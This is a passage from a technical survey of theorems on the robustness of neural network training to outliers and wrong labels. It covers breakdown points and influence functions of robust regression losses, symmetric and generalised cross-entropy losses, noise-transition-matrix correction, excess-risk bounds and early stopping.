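The absolute loss also has bounded influence, although it does not redescend. It corresponds to maximum likelihood under Laplace noise with a known scale, and Ghosh and Jana show that maximum likelihood has bounded influence on predictions exactly when the assumed noise has exponential tails, as Laplace noise does. If the scale is also estimated by maximum likelihood, its influence function is unbounded for every noise distribution they allow.

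The theorem assumes smooth activations, clean data that follow the model exactly and, in effect, symmetric noise. Ghosh and Jana extend it to ReLU networks by replacing max(0, x) with the smooth function log(1 + e^(mx))/m and letting m grow. To cover unusual inputs as well as unusual responses, they need the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights to stay bounded over all inputs. In a ReLU network, this gradient generally grows with the size of the input. Scaling the inputs to between 0 and 1 keeps it bounded for fixed weights, but an input with a misplaced decimal point can fall outside that range unless the analyst clips it.

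A further assumption is that two sets of weights can produce the same function only through known symmetries, such as swapping two neurons. Ordinary networks violate this when, for example, a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, because its incoming weights can then take any values without changing the function. Such weight settings exist whenever a network has more neurons than it needs, so the assumption holds only after excluding them. The influence on predictions is less sensitive to this problem than the influence on individual weights, because equivalent settings give the same predictions.

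In very large networks, the gradients at all n training inputs are often linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as observations. H is then 1 between a training input and itself and 0 between different training inputs, so a wrong label affects the prediction at its own input but at no other training input. Under squared loss, that prediction changes by the same amount as the label, so the network fits the label exactly. The effect at new inputs still depends on the architecture.

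Ghosh and Jana use whole distributions because earlier calculations of how individual observations influence trained networks were hard to interpret. This simplifies the mathematics, but the theorem then applies less directly to a dataset with one label per input. That limitation matters more for the breakdown point than for the influence function.

### The 50% breakdown theorem

Ghosh and Jana count a network as broken when its prediction at some training input, or its estimate of σ, grows without limit. They replace a share ε of the distribution of Y at every input with contamination that moves towards infinity. They prove that the global minimiser of the β-loss has a breakdown point of 50% for every β between 0 and 1, except at β = 0, where the breakdown point is zero.

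Besides identifiability, the theorem requires the assumed noise density to have a concave logarithm, as the Gaussian, Laplace and logistic densities do. The clean data must follow this model with the same σ at every input, and σ must stay above σ₀. The contaminating distributions must have densities that are not infinitely concentrated, and their mass must eventually leave every bounded interval. The proof builds on *Asymptotic breakdown point analysis of the minimum density power divergence estimator* (Jana, Roy and colleagues, 2025), which extended the theory to observations with different distributions, as regression requires.

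The argument that a broken network must have a higher loss than the true function whenever ε is below one half assumes that the outliers and the broken network's predictions have negligible overlap. This is true if the predictions and the outliers go to infinity in different directions, but not if the predictions follow the outliers.

A constant prediction is enough to show the difference. Let 60% of the labels be Gaussian around 0 with standard deviation 1, and the other 40% Gaussian around a distant value m with standard deviation 0.1. With β = 0.5 and the best σ for each fit, the loss, leaving out the constant 1/β, is about −0.42 for a prediction near 0 and −0.45 for a prediction of m. The global minimum is therefore at the outliers, however far away they are. These outliers meet the stated conditions, so the 50% figure does not hold in general.

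The fit follows the outliers because they are packed closely together, and a tight cluster appears to fit very well when σ is small. Such outliers could come from an instrument that returns nearly the same reading whenever it fails. If the outliers are at least as spread out as the clean noise, the same calculation for a constant prediction does give a breakdown point of 50%. Fixing σ at its true value also helps, because outliers as tightly packed as those in the example then take over only when they make up about 45% of the data.

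Results for simpler models include the missing restrictions. According to *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2023), earlier proofs of a 50% breakdown point for a central value held the noise scale fixed. *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (Roy, Basu and colleagues, 2026) also proves 50% for a central value, provided that the outliers have the same distribution as the clean data apart from a shift. For general parametric models, its lower bound on the breakdown point of the β-divergence is β/(1+β) for β up to 1, which gives 9% for β = 0.1, 33% for β = 0.5 and 50% for β = 1. This bound also requires that the outliers are no more concentrated than the model as it breaks down, and it covers independent draws from one distribution, not networks.

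### One label per input

The breakdown theorem assumes that every input has the same contaminated share ε, so correct responses outnumber wrong ones at every input. A real dataset usually has only one label per input, so when that label is corrupted, the input has no correct label. The theorem also does not cover errors concentrated in one part of the input space, like those of the rent office that misrecorded its whole district.

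A flexible network can fit a wrong label with a narrow spike while leaving its other predictions unchanged. This raises the label's weight from almost 0 to 1, which lowers the β-loss. The global minimiser on the actual sample would therefore include the spike, whose height would grow without bound as the label did. If a network has unbounded outputs and enough capacity to add the spike, a single wrong label is enough to cause breakdown by Ghosh and Jana's definition.

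Estimating σ favours memorisation even more strongly. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the lower limit σ₀ is 0.001 and β = 0.5. The true function has a loss of about −3.3 on clean data, again omitting the constant. A network that fits 35% of the labels exactly, misses the rest by a wide margin and sets σ to 0.001 has a loss of about −4.7. Raising σ₀ towards the plausible size of the noise reduces the advantage of such solutions, so the limit affects memorisation as well as numerical stability.

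Gradient training need not find such solutions. Once the network fits most of the data and σ has shrunk, a distant outlier has almost no effect on the gradient, so training is unlikely to produce a spike there. This protects against false labels, though it can also leave a genuine peak unfitted. In one of Ghosh and Jana's simulations, a network with 10,351 weights and only 800 observations stayed close to the true curve even with 30% outliers. The network had more than enough weights to memorise the labels, so a theorem about the global minimiser cannot explain this result, but the path taken during training probably can.

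The noise assumptions are also worth checking in practice, because skewed noise can bias the fit. In the earlier example, where the noise is 99 with probability 1% and −1 otherwise, the β-loss would treat the value 99 as an outlier and place the fit almost exactly 1 below the true mean, compared with 0.90 below for Huber's loss with τ = 10. At a fixed β, more data do not reduce this bias.

### When one observation can break a network

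Werner instead counts a network as broken when its weights can grow without limit during training. Unlike Ghosh and Jana's definition, this one applies to the training algorithm and the actual sample. But weights can grow without harming the predictions. A network with logistic neurons that learns a genuine jump keeps increasing its weights to make the jump steeper, so it could count as broken even on clean data.

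For corrupted outputs, Werner's first result gives a breakdown point of 1/n for every unbounded loss whose derivative does not vanish as the residual grows, including the squared, absolute and Huber losses. The result assumes that the network's output is unbounded and that training averages all the gradients. With squared loss, a sufficiently extreme label makes the first gradient step arbitrarily large. For losses with a bounded derivative, Werner argues that the outlier adds a constant term to every gradient step, which eventually drives the weights to infinity.

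This second argument leaves out the clean data, which counteract the corrupted point. The seven weighings can be treated as training data for a network that consists only of an output constant. After the clerk's error, the Huber estimate rises only to 10.02, where the six good readings balance the bad one. But in a network that can fit a spike at the corrupted input, the clean data may not constrain the prediction there. The prediction can then follow the label without limit, so Werner's conclusion may still hold for flexible networks, though for a different reason.

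Trimming raises the breakdown point in Werner's analysis. If each step averages only the h smallest of the n gradients, the breakdown point is (n − h + 1)/n, or 25.1% when training keeps 750 of 1,000 gradients. This assumes the data is corrupted before training starts. An attacker who sees the predictions after every pass can keep half the labels slightly above those predictions. Trimming then discards the correct labels, and the fit drifts upwards forever.

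Corrupted inputs are a more serious problem for convex losses, as linear regression shows. Suppose 99 clean observations have inputs between −1 and 1, the model is Y = bX, and training minimises the absolute loss. Someone adds a false observation with X = 100 and Y = 100,000. Changing b by one unit changes the false observation's residual by 100 and all the clean residuals together by at most 99. The best slope therefore fits the false observation exactly, at b = 1,000, whatever the clean data are. A larger Y would push b further, and a large enough X would let one false observation determine the slope in a sample of any size. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

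The Huber loss has the same weakness, because the gradient of a convex loss never shrinks in magnitude as a residual grows. Bounded losses, such as Tukey's and the β-loss with fixed σ, do not have this weakness at their global minimum. Fitting the false observation can lower the total loss by at most the maximum loss of one observation, while abandoning the clean line would add nearly that much for most of the other 99.

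The gradient for a first-layer weight is the input multiplied by an error signal backpropagated from the output. Werner proves that one corrupted observation is enough to cause breakdown if, at the starting weights, this signal shrinks more slowly than the input grows. Even one corrupted entry can be enough, which in a dataset of 1,000 observations with 50 inputs each is one entry in 50,000. If the corrupted input instead switches a ReLU neuron off, later training steps may switch it on again, so Werner gives no general breakdown point for corrupted inputs.

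Even when breakdown occurs, the damage may be local. If the clean inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a false one lies at 100, a ReLU network can bend towards the false point just above 1, leaving its predictions between 0 and 1 unchanged. A straight line cannot move towards the false point without also changing those predictions. This may be one reason why outliers in the inputs did little damage in Rusiecki's small experiment.

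### Why the error bounds do not contradict a zero breakdown point

The Huber error bounds in the earlier sections apply to networks with outputs truncated at ±M. If breakdown is defined in terms of predictions, these networks never break down, because their outputs are bounded. In the rent example, with M = 1,500 euros, predictions would be wrong by at most 3,000 euros even if training failed completely.

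For truncated functions, a useful measure of robustness is the size of the error within the permitted range. Chinot's contamination term for convex classes of functions grows with the Huber threshold, which must be at least 4M. Doubling M would therefore roughly double the 660 euros that 5% corruption added to the bound in the rent example. The guarantee disappears as M goes to infinity, so the bound is compatible with a zero breakdown point for unlimited outputs. Chinot's result also assumes that the inputs are uncorrupted, so it does not cover the leverage point that ruins a convex loss.

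### Choosing β and paying for it

On clean Gaussian data, down-weighting large residuals loses some information. For a model with a fixed number of weights and a large sample, the variance of the fit is (1 + β²/(1+2β))^(3/2) times that of least squares. The next table lists this ratio alongside measures of robustness. The influence columns are in units of σH, and the last column is the lower bound from Roy and colleagues for simpler models.

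| β | Extra variance on clean data | Largest influence | Influence at 5σ | Breakdown point at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | unlimited | 5 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.21 | 1.65 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.64 | 0.17 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 1.58 | 0.02 | 33% |
| 1 | 54% | 1.72 | 0.00005 | 50% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 loses little efficiency on clean data and removes most of the influence of a 5σ outlier. At β = 1 the loss is almost as large as that from using a median instead of a mean. Networks can lose more efficiency than the formula predicts. In the simulation with 10,351 weights, the clean-data test error rose from 0.0126 under least squares to 0.0164 at β = 1. Since 0.01 of each figure is noise in the test labels, the network's own error grew about 2.5-fold, compared with the predicted 1.54-fold.

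The right β depends on how much of the data is contaminated, which the analyst rarely knows. Ghosh and Jana recommend trying several values between 0 and 1 and comparing their errors on held-out data after discarding the largest errors. On their three real datasets, they discarded the largest 20%, and the best values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The share to discard is a guess about contamination too. This check would also miss the peak described earlier, because the 10% of correct observations that training ignored would have errors among those discarded. Plotting the largest residuals against the inputs can help, because residuals from a peak cluster in one region while random errors are scattered.

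Roy and colleagues approach the trade-off from the other side, by fixing the breakdown point first and then looking for the most efficient divergence. They consider a large family that includes the β-divergence, and their solution adds an exponent φ. With α in the role of β, the method minimises

(1/(1+α)) × (∫f^(1+α))^φ − (1/α) × (average of f^α)^φ.

Setting φ = 1 gives the β-divergence. For a required breakdown point ε*, the φ that minimizes worst-case variance is −log(1 + 1/α)/log(1 − ε*) for any parametric model. With α = 0.5, this gives φ = 1.58 for a breakdown point of 1/2 and φ = 2.71 for 1/3. Among β-divergences with β up to 1, only β = 1 is optimal by this criterion, and its breakdown point is 1/2.

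In one test, Roy and colleagues estimated the scale of a gamma distribution from data contaminated by draws from a much wider one. The β-divergence estimator with β = 1 tolerated 35% contamination and had a variance of 0.80 on clean data. Keeping α = 1 but raising φ to 1.61 increased the tolerated contamination to 50% and lowered the variance to 0.61.

This improvement would not carry over directly to a network's predictions. When σ is fixed and the noise is Gaussian, ∫f^(1+α) does not depend on the network, and every φ > 0 gives the same best fit. The exponent can affect the predictions only through the estimate of σ, which determines which residuals count as large. A better estimate of σ could still help, because tight clusters and memorised labels can distort the fit when σ is too small. Nobody seems to have tested the new divergence on a regression network.

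Using the optimal φ still requires choosing α. Roy and colleagues suggest starting with a guess, fitting the model, calculating the α that would give the smallest variance at that fit, and repeating. They have not proved that this procedure converges, and they warn that a very small α requires a large φ and makes the estimates numerically unstable. Other divergences can also be used, such as the K-divergence, with which Sorek and Todros trained regression networks in 2024.

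## Theorems on classifiers trained with wrong labels

For each input, a neural network classifier outputs K class probabilities that sum to 1 and predicts the class with the highest probability. Let f be the probability it gives to an observation's label. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, −log f, and minimizing it is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation.

A wrong class label can't be off by a large amount, as a wrong rent can, but its loss can still be very large because the loss depends on the network's confidence. If f is the probability the network gives to the label, cross-entropy is 0.7 at f = 0.5, 4.6 at f = 0.01 and 13.8 at f = 0.000001. A network that is almost certain a photo shows a cat therefore has a very large loss if the label is "dog".

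Most theorems assume a pattern for the errors. Under uniform noise, every label is wrong with the same probability η, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. Under class-dependent noise, the error probabilities depend on the true class, so annotators might confuse cats with dogs more often than with aeroplanes. Under input-dependent noise, they also depend on the input, so blurred photos might be mislabelled more often than sharp ones.

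### Losses that sum to a constant

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, give a condition under which uniform noise does not change which network is best. They call a loss symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the network predicts. Suppose the loss for the true label is L. The losses for the other labels then add up to C − L, so the expected loss under uniform noise is

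(1 − η)L + η(C − L)/(K − 1) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))L + ηC/(K − 1).

Averaging over inputs gives the same equation for the risk, which is the expected loss on new data. The noisy risk is the clean risk times a factor, plus a constant. If the factor is positive, the network with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk.

With ten classes and 40% noise, the factor is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. It stays positive up to 90% noise, where all ten labels are equally likely and so contain no information. With two classes, the limit is 50%.

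Absolute error is symmetric, meaning that its sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the classifier predicts. If we code a label as 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, the absolute differences from the predicted probabilities add up to 2 − 2f, where f is the predicted probability of the label's class. The predicted probabilities sum to 1, so the total over all K labels is always 2K − 2. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum over ten labels is about 23 when all the probabilities are equal and grows without limit as any of them approaches zero.

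The next table compares two networks on ten classes. Network A always gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and network B gives it 0.60. Both divide the rest equally among the other classes.

| Expected loss | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, clean labels | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy, 40% uniform noise | 2.73 | 1.55 |
| Absolute error, clean labels | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Absolute error, 40% uniform noise | 0.81 | 1.24 |

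Label noise reverses the ranking of the networks under cross-entropy but not under absolute error. Network B has the lowest possible cross-entropy on the noisy data because its predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the noisy labels.

Both networks still predict the right class every time. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, cross-entropy also leads to the right class under uniform noise, though with too little confidence. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues point out in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) that less flexible models lack this guarantee, and that even mild uniform noise can reduce a linear classifier to random guessing. Symmetric losses protect these models too, because the equation holds for each candidate function separately.

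Absolute error has the opposite fault. Its expected value is linear in the predicted probabilities, so minimising it puts all the probability on the most likely class. If a photo shows a cat with probability 0.6, the best prediction under this loss is a cat with probability 1. An appendix by Ghosh and colleagues incorrectly gives the true class probabilities as the minimiser, but their conclusion that the loss leads to the right class still holds.

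A symmetric loss can be convex in the network's raw scores only if it is linear in them. The losses for all labels sum to a constant, so each label's loss equals that constant minus the other losses. If all of them are convex, each is also concave, and therefore linear. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that only one convex symmetric loss is possible under mild conditions, such as treating all classes alike. Because a linear loss has no minimum unless something limits the scores, most symmetric losses in use are not convex.

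Dividing any positive loss by its sum over all labels makes it symmetric (*A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, 2023). Such robust losses often underfit, so practitioners combine them with cross-entropy and give up exact symmetry.

### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, propose a compromise between the two losses:

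(1 − f^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

The generalised cross-entropy loss is (1 − f^q)/q, where f is the probability the network assigns to the observed label. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches the ordinary cross-entropy, −log f. At q = 1 it is 1 − f, which is half the absolute error. Its derivative with respect to f is −f^(q−1), compared with −1/f for cross-entropy, so it multiplies each observation's cross-entropy gradient by f^q.

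| Probability f of the given label | Cross-entropy | q = 0.7 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

At q = 0.7, the gradient for a label with a predicted probability of 0.01 is 4% of its cross-entropy gradient. This limits the effect of a wrong label that contradicts a confident prediction, but it also limits the effect of a correct label that the network has not yet learnt, as with redescending losses in regression.

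This makes absolute error hard to train with. On correctly labelled photos in 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu needed 2,000 passes through the data to reach 38% accuracy with absolute error, but only seven to reach 40% with cross-entropy. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.01, so all the gradients start small. The Adam optimiser they used largely compensates for this, but not for differences between observations. An observation with f = 0.5 soon has 50 times the weight of one with f = 0.01.

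Generalised cross-entropy is not exactly symmetric for q below 1, but its sum over all labels stays within fixed limits. Zhang and Sabuncu use this to show that, under uniform noise, the network with the lowest noisy risk has a clean risk above the minimum by at most

η(K^(1−q) − 1)/(q(K − 1 − ηK)).

For ten classes, 40% noise and q = 0.7, the bound is 0.11, where the largest possible loss is 1.43. The bound is zero at q = 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. If some network fits the clean data perfectly, the bound also limits the number of wrong predictions. A prediction can be wrong only if the network gives the true class a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least 0.55, so at most 21% of predictions can be wrong. The true figure may be far lower. A fully flexible network would make no mistakes here and would give the true class a probability of 0.998.

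### The term that generalised cross-entropy leaves out

Generalised cross-entropy is closely related to the β-divergence of the previous section. With f₁, …, f_K as the predicted probabilities, the β-divergence loss for one observation is

Σⱼ fⱼ^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β)f^β + 1/β.

With q = β, the terms containing the observed label equal (1 + β) times the generalised cross-entropy, up to a constant. Generalised cross-entropy omits the first sum, which depends only on the model. This sum grows as the predicted probabilities become more concentrated, so it penalises confident predictions. The corresponding term in regression with Gaussian noise and a fixed σ is constant.

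The β-divergence includes this term, and its minimiser equals the true class probabilities. Generalised cross-entropy omits the term, so its minimiser is proportional to those probabilities raised to the power 1/(1 − q). If a photo shows a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4, minimising the β-divergence gives the cat a probability of 0.6, while minimising generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 gives it 0.79. Under label noise, the β-divergence reproduces the noisy probabilities, so in the ten-class example with 40% noise it gives the true class a probability of 0.6, as cross-entropy does.

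In *rSDNet*, Jana and Ghosh (2026) train classifiers with the S-divergences, a two-parameter family that includes this loss. They prove a bound on the excess clean risk under uniform noise, similar to that of Zhang and Sabuncu. For the β-divergence with β = 0.7, ten classes and 40% noise, the bound is 0.83. The loss on a wrong prediction can be as low as 0.55, so the bound alone does not rule out a network that is always wrong. Their stronger result is that the minimiser matches the class probabilities. Uniform noise below 90% leaves the most likely class unchanged, so the minimiser still predicts that class.

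*No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (Majumdar, Deo and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the network's weights are unique up to known symmetries, which ordinary networks violate. It shows that as the sample grows, the best-fitting weights approach the set of all weights that produce the true class probabilities. The theorem assumes that this set is not empty and that the weights stay within fixed limits, and it gives no rate of convergence. Majumdar and colleagues write out the proof for the ordinary likelihood with two classes. Extending it to S-divergences looks straightforward because those losses are bounded. However, the result concerns uncorrupted data, so it does not establish robustness.

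### When the noise depends on the class

Suppose annotators label 20% of cats as dogs and all dogs correctly. A blurred photo shows a cat with probability 0.55. Its label is then "cat" with probability 0.44 and "dog" with probability 0.56, so a symmetric loss leads to the wrong answer even with unlimited data. No other loss can fix this without information about the noise, because a photo that shows a dog with probability 0.56 and has no label noise would produce the same data.

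Ghosh and colleagues prove that absolute error tolerates class-dependent noise under two conditions. Some network must have zero expected loss on clean labels, which excludes ambiguous photos like the one above. Examples of each class must also receive the correct label more often than any particular wrong one.

The result for symmetric losses under input-dependent noise applies only when wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. With K classes, if the lowest clean risk is ρ and the noise rate never exceeds η_max, the network with the lowest noisy risk has a clean risk of at most ρ/(1 − Kη_max/(K − 1)). For ten classes, the bound is 1.8ρ when the rate is at most 40% and 9ρ when it is at most 80%. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes a wider family, asymmetric losses, which includes the symmetric ones and also tolerates noise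 when clean labels dominate.

### Loss correction

An analyst who knows the error probabilities can recover the right answer for the blurred photo. These probabilities form the noise-transition matrix T, which has one row for each true class and one column for each observed label. In the example, the row for cats is (0.8, 0.2) and the row for dogs is (0, 1). Patrini and colleagues use T in two ways.

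Backward correction multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse of T. An observation with the label "cat" then has the loss 1.25L(cat) − 0.25L(dog), and one with the label "dog" has the loss L(dog). For a true cat, the average is

0.8 × (1.25L(cat) − 0.25L(dog)) + 0.2L(dog) = L(cat).

The expected corrected loss equals the clean loss for a network of any size. In practice, however, the negative weight causes a problem with cross-entropy, because L(dog) goes to infinity as the predicted probability of a dog goes to zero. Training can therefore lower the corrected loss without limit at any observation labeled "cat".

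Forward correction instead applies T to the predictions. If the network gives the blurred photo a 0.55 probability of being a cat, the method converts this to 0.44 for the label "cat", then computes cross-entropy with the observed label. This loss cannot become negative. Patrini and colleagues prove that it has the same minimiser on noisy data as ordinary cross-entropy has on clean data. Their theorem, unlike the one for backward correction, requires a network flexible enough to represent the true class probabilities.

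Both corrections require the matrix T to have an inverse and to be the same for every input. If annotators labelled cats and dogs by tossing a coin, the two rows of T would be equal, so T would have no inverse and the labels would contain no information about the true classes.

### Errors in the matrix

In the example, the corrected probability of a cat is 0.44 divided by the assumed share of cats with the right label. The correct share, 0.8, gives 0.55. An analyst who assumed 0.9 would get 0.49 and choose "dog", while one who assumed 0.7 would get 0.63. The same error of 0.1 matters more when the noise is heavy. If only 30% of cats had the right label but the analyst assumed 20%, every estimated cat probability would be 1.5 times too high, capped at 1.

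Under uniform noise, using the wrong noise rate η distorts the estimated class probabilities but doesn't change their order. With ten classes and 80% noise, an analyst who assumed 70% would estimate a probability of 0.55 for a class that is actually certain, but would still rank that class as most likely.

Patrini and colleagues estimate T from "perfect examples", inputs that certainly belong to one class. For a photo that is certainly a cat, the probabilities of the noisy labels are the cat row of T, and a network trained on the noisy data can estimate them. If the clearest cat photo is a cat with probability 0.9 and otherwise a dog, the method estimates the share of correct labels as 0.72 instead of 0.8, and the blurred photo's corrected probability becomes 0.61.

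The network's estimates of the noisy probabilities add further error. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (2021) shows that if these estimates were perfect, the chance of an error above t in one entry of T would be at most 2exp(−2t²m), where m is the number of examples per class. About 740 examples per class would give an error below 0.05 with 95% probability. *Dual T* (2020) reduces the error from imperfect estimates by splitting T into two matrices that are easier to estimate.

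*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) relies on a weaker condition than accurate probabilities. It trains binary classifiers that weight the two kinds of mistake unequally, and the error in T is small if their excess risk is small. With logistic loss, the error bound scales with the square root of the excess risk, so halving the bound requires cutting the excess risk to a quarter. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate T from a small set of clean labels.

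### Excess-risk bounds

Random label noise is compatible with the usual assumptions of learning theory, because the observations can still be independent draws from one distribution, the noisy one. Standard theorems can therefore bound the excess risk on noisy data. A further argument is needed to convert this into a bound for clean data.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, do this with a measure called relative signal strength. At each input, they take the gap in probability between the most likely noisy label and each other label, and divide it by the corresponding gap for the clean labels. The relative signal strength is the smallest of these ratios. With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, it is 0.56 at every input. It is zero where noise changes the most likely class, as it does for the blurred photo.

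Suppose the signal strength exceeds κ except on a share ε of the inputs. If a classifier makes the fewest possible errors on the noisy training labels, its expected excess error rate on clean data is at most of order

ε + √(V/n)/κ,

where V measures the complexity of the class of classifiers and logarithms are left out. Under uniform noise, ε is zero and more data can remove all the excess error. This is possible because uniform errors never favour a particular wrong class, unlike the arbitrary contamination in the regression theorems. Noise still makes learning slower. With ten classes, the second term requires about 3 times as much data at 40% noise and 81 times as much at 80%.

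No method that uses only noisy data can guarantee an excess error below ε(K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes and ε is the fraction of inputs at which noise can hide the true class. For ten classes and ε = 5%, this lower bound is 4.5 percentage points. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves a similar lower bound for two classes, proportional to the noise level.

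Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the noise is nearly optimal. Their lower bound covers methods that use no other information about the noise, so it does not conflict with loss correction. If the noise transition matrix T is known and is the same for every input, the clean label probabilities can be recovered from the noisy ones. The upper bound applies to a classifier that minimises the number of training errors, which gradient training does not do directly.

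For deep ReLU networks, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels*, limit the product of the layers' weight norms to B. With independent data, d inputs and a target of smoothness α, they bound the excess noisy risk by a quantity of order

B/√n + B^(−α/(d+1)),

ignoring the depth and the number of classes. The best choice of B gives a rate of n^(−α/(2(d+1+α))). With ten inputs and α = 2, this is n^(−1/13), so halving the bound takes about 8,000 times as much data. For comparison, *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves a rate of about n^(−1/6) for logistic loss on uncorrupted data with the same smoothness and number of inputs, so halving takes 64 times as much.

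Liu and colleagues bound only the noisy risk of a network trained on noisy labels, which does not necessarily limit its clean risk. In the earlier table, for example, network B has the lower noisy cross-entropy but the higher clean cross-entropy. For absolute error under uniform noise, the symmetric-loss equation converts the bound on noisy risk into a bound on excess clean risk. With ten classes and 40% noise, the excess clean risk is at most 1.8 times the noisy-risk bound.

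The version of their bound for dependent data cannot be right as printed. It divides the data into blocks of length a, and its first term is of order B/√(na). For independent data, the bound would hold with a single block of length n, giving an error of order 1/n. That is smaller than ordinary sampling fluctuations, which are of order 1/√n.

### Networks that can fit every label

The results for symmetric losses, generalised cross-entropy and loss correction compare risks averaged over the whole distribution. A network that gives every label in a finite training set a probability of 1 has zero training loss under cross-entropy, absolute error, generalised cross-entropy and the β-divergence. If the network is large enough to do this, its training loss is lowest when it fits all the wrong labels too. The bound of Zhu and colleagues gives no information in this case, because V is at least of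 order n.

Even an exact matrix T does not help, because the forward-corrected loss for a photo labelled "dog" in the earlier example, −log(0.2f_cat + f_dog), is lowest when the network is certain of a dog. Zhang and Sabuncu noted in 2018 that minimising the corrected loss is then equivalent to minimising ordinary cross-entropy, if each label most often comes from its own class.

Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, tested forward correction with the true noise transition matrix. Accuracy rose at first, then fell to the level of training without correction. Their theorem about the final state assumes that the training set contains every possible input exactly once, so it describes predictions at the training inputs but not how a network behaves between them.

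A robust loss can also fail by learning too little. In experiments by Majumdar and colleagues, several robust losses produced networks that predicted the same class for every input, even with clean labels. Their convergence theorem does not rule this out, because it guarantees only convergence to a stationary point, as in the regression case.

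## Theorems on gradient training and on networks that fit every label

An interpolating network fits every training label exactly, so all its residuals are zero and it minimises the squared, absolute, Huber and Tukey biweight losses at once. For example, if a clerk enters a rent of 1,000 euros as 10,000, the network predicts 10,000 for that flat whichever of these losses the analyst chose.

Interpolating networks can differ greatly at new inputs. One might equal f₀ except for a narrow spike at each input with a noisy label, while another is wrong almost everywhere between the training inputs. Both have the lowest possible training loss, so a theorem that covers every empirical risk minimiser gives the same guarantee for both.

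The rate theorems for heavy-tailed noise, including those of Ding and colleagues, are of this type, and they give no useful bound for large networks. With depth 10 and width 1,000, (NL)² is 100 million, and a factor of log(NL) raises the complexity to about 920 million. The effective sample size stays below 1 until n exceeds that number, and a useful bound would take far more observations, even if every constant were 1. Such a network may still predict well, but a guarantee has to rely on something other than its size and training loss.

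In a linear model with more weights than observations, the loss does not affect which interpolating solution training reaches. Whatever the loss, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, and only one solution reachable this way fits all the labels. If training starts from zero, this is the solution with the smallest weights, known as the minimum-norm interpolator. Squared and Huber loss therefore lead to the same function. A very wide network whose weights hardly move during training behaves almost like a linear model, so the same argument roughly applies to it.

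The loss affects how soon training fits each label. Suppose each training prediction moves towards its label at a speed equal to the pull ψ, independently of the others. An ordinary label starts with a residual of 1 and an outlier with a residual of 1,000. By time 3, squared loss has removed 95% of both residuals, so the prediction at the outlier has moved by 950. The Huber loss with τ = 1 removes as much of the ordinary residual but moves the prediction at the outlier by only 3, so fitting the outlier would take about 1,000 units of time. Robust losses can therefore delay the fitting of outliers, but this helps only if training stops before it fits them.

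An analyst can thus stop or regularise before the network interpolates, or let it interpolate and hope that gradient descent prefers a harmless solution.

### Why gradient descent can fit correct labels first

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove that stopping training early can protect a network against wrong labels. They assume that the inputs form K tight clusters of radius h. All inputs in a cluster have the same correct label, a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes are at least g apart. Up to a share ε of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation and fixed output weights. Gradient descent on squared loss trains the hidden layer from random starting weights.

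If the clusters are tight enough, the network is wide enough and ε is at most g/8, then with high probability training needs at most on the order of K steps. After those steps, the prediction at every training input is closer to the correct label than to any other, even where the given label is wrong. The required width depends on the number of clusters and on how distinct their centres are, but not on the sample size.

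With two classes labelled −1 and 1, the theorem tolerates 25% wrong labels. With ten evenly spaced labels, g is 2/9 and the theorem tolerates only 2.8%. The limit depends on g because squared loss draws the predictions in a cluster towards the average label. If the correct label is 1 and a share ε of the labels is −1, the average is 1 − 2ε, which is closer to 1 than to any other label only while ε is below g/4. A better proof could therefore at most double the tolerated share for this method.

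The proof relies on the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per training input and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which a prediction changes with a weight. Two nearly identical inputs have nearly identical rows, so any small change in the weights moves both predictions by nearly the same amount. When the inputs form K tight clusters, the Jacobian has about K large singular values, which correspond to moving the predictions for a whole cluster together. The remaining singular values are small and correspond to separating the predictions for inputs in the same cluster.

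If eight of ten nearly identical inputs have the label 1 and two have the wrong label −1, the labels average 0.6, with deviations of 0.4 and −1.6. Gradient descent soon brings all ten predictions close to 0.6, which is nearer to 1 than to −1, so the network predicts the correct label for all ten. To fit the deviations, it has to separate inputs that are almost the same. Each part of the residual shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of its singular value. If the singular values for the deviations are 100 times smaller than the one for the average, fitting the deviations takes about 10,000 times as many steps.

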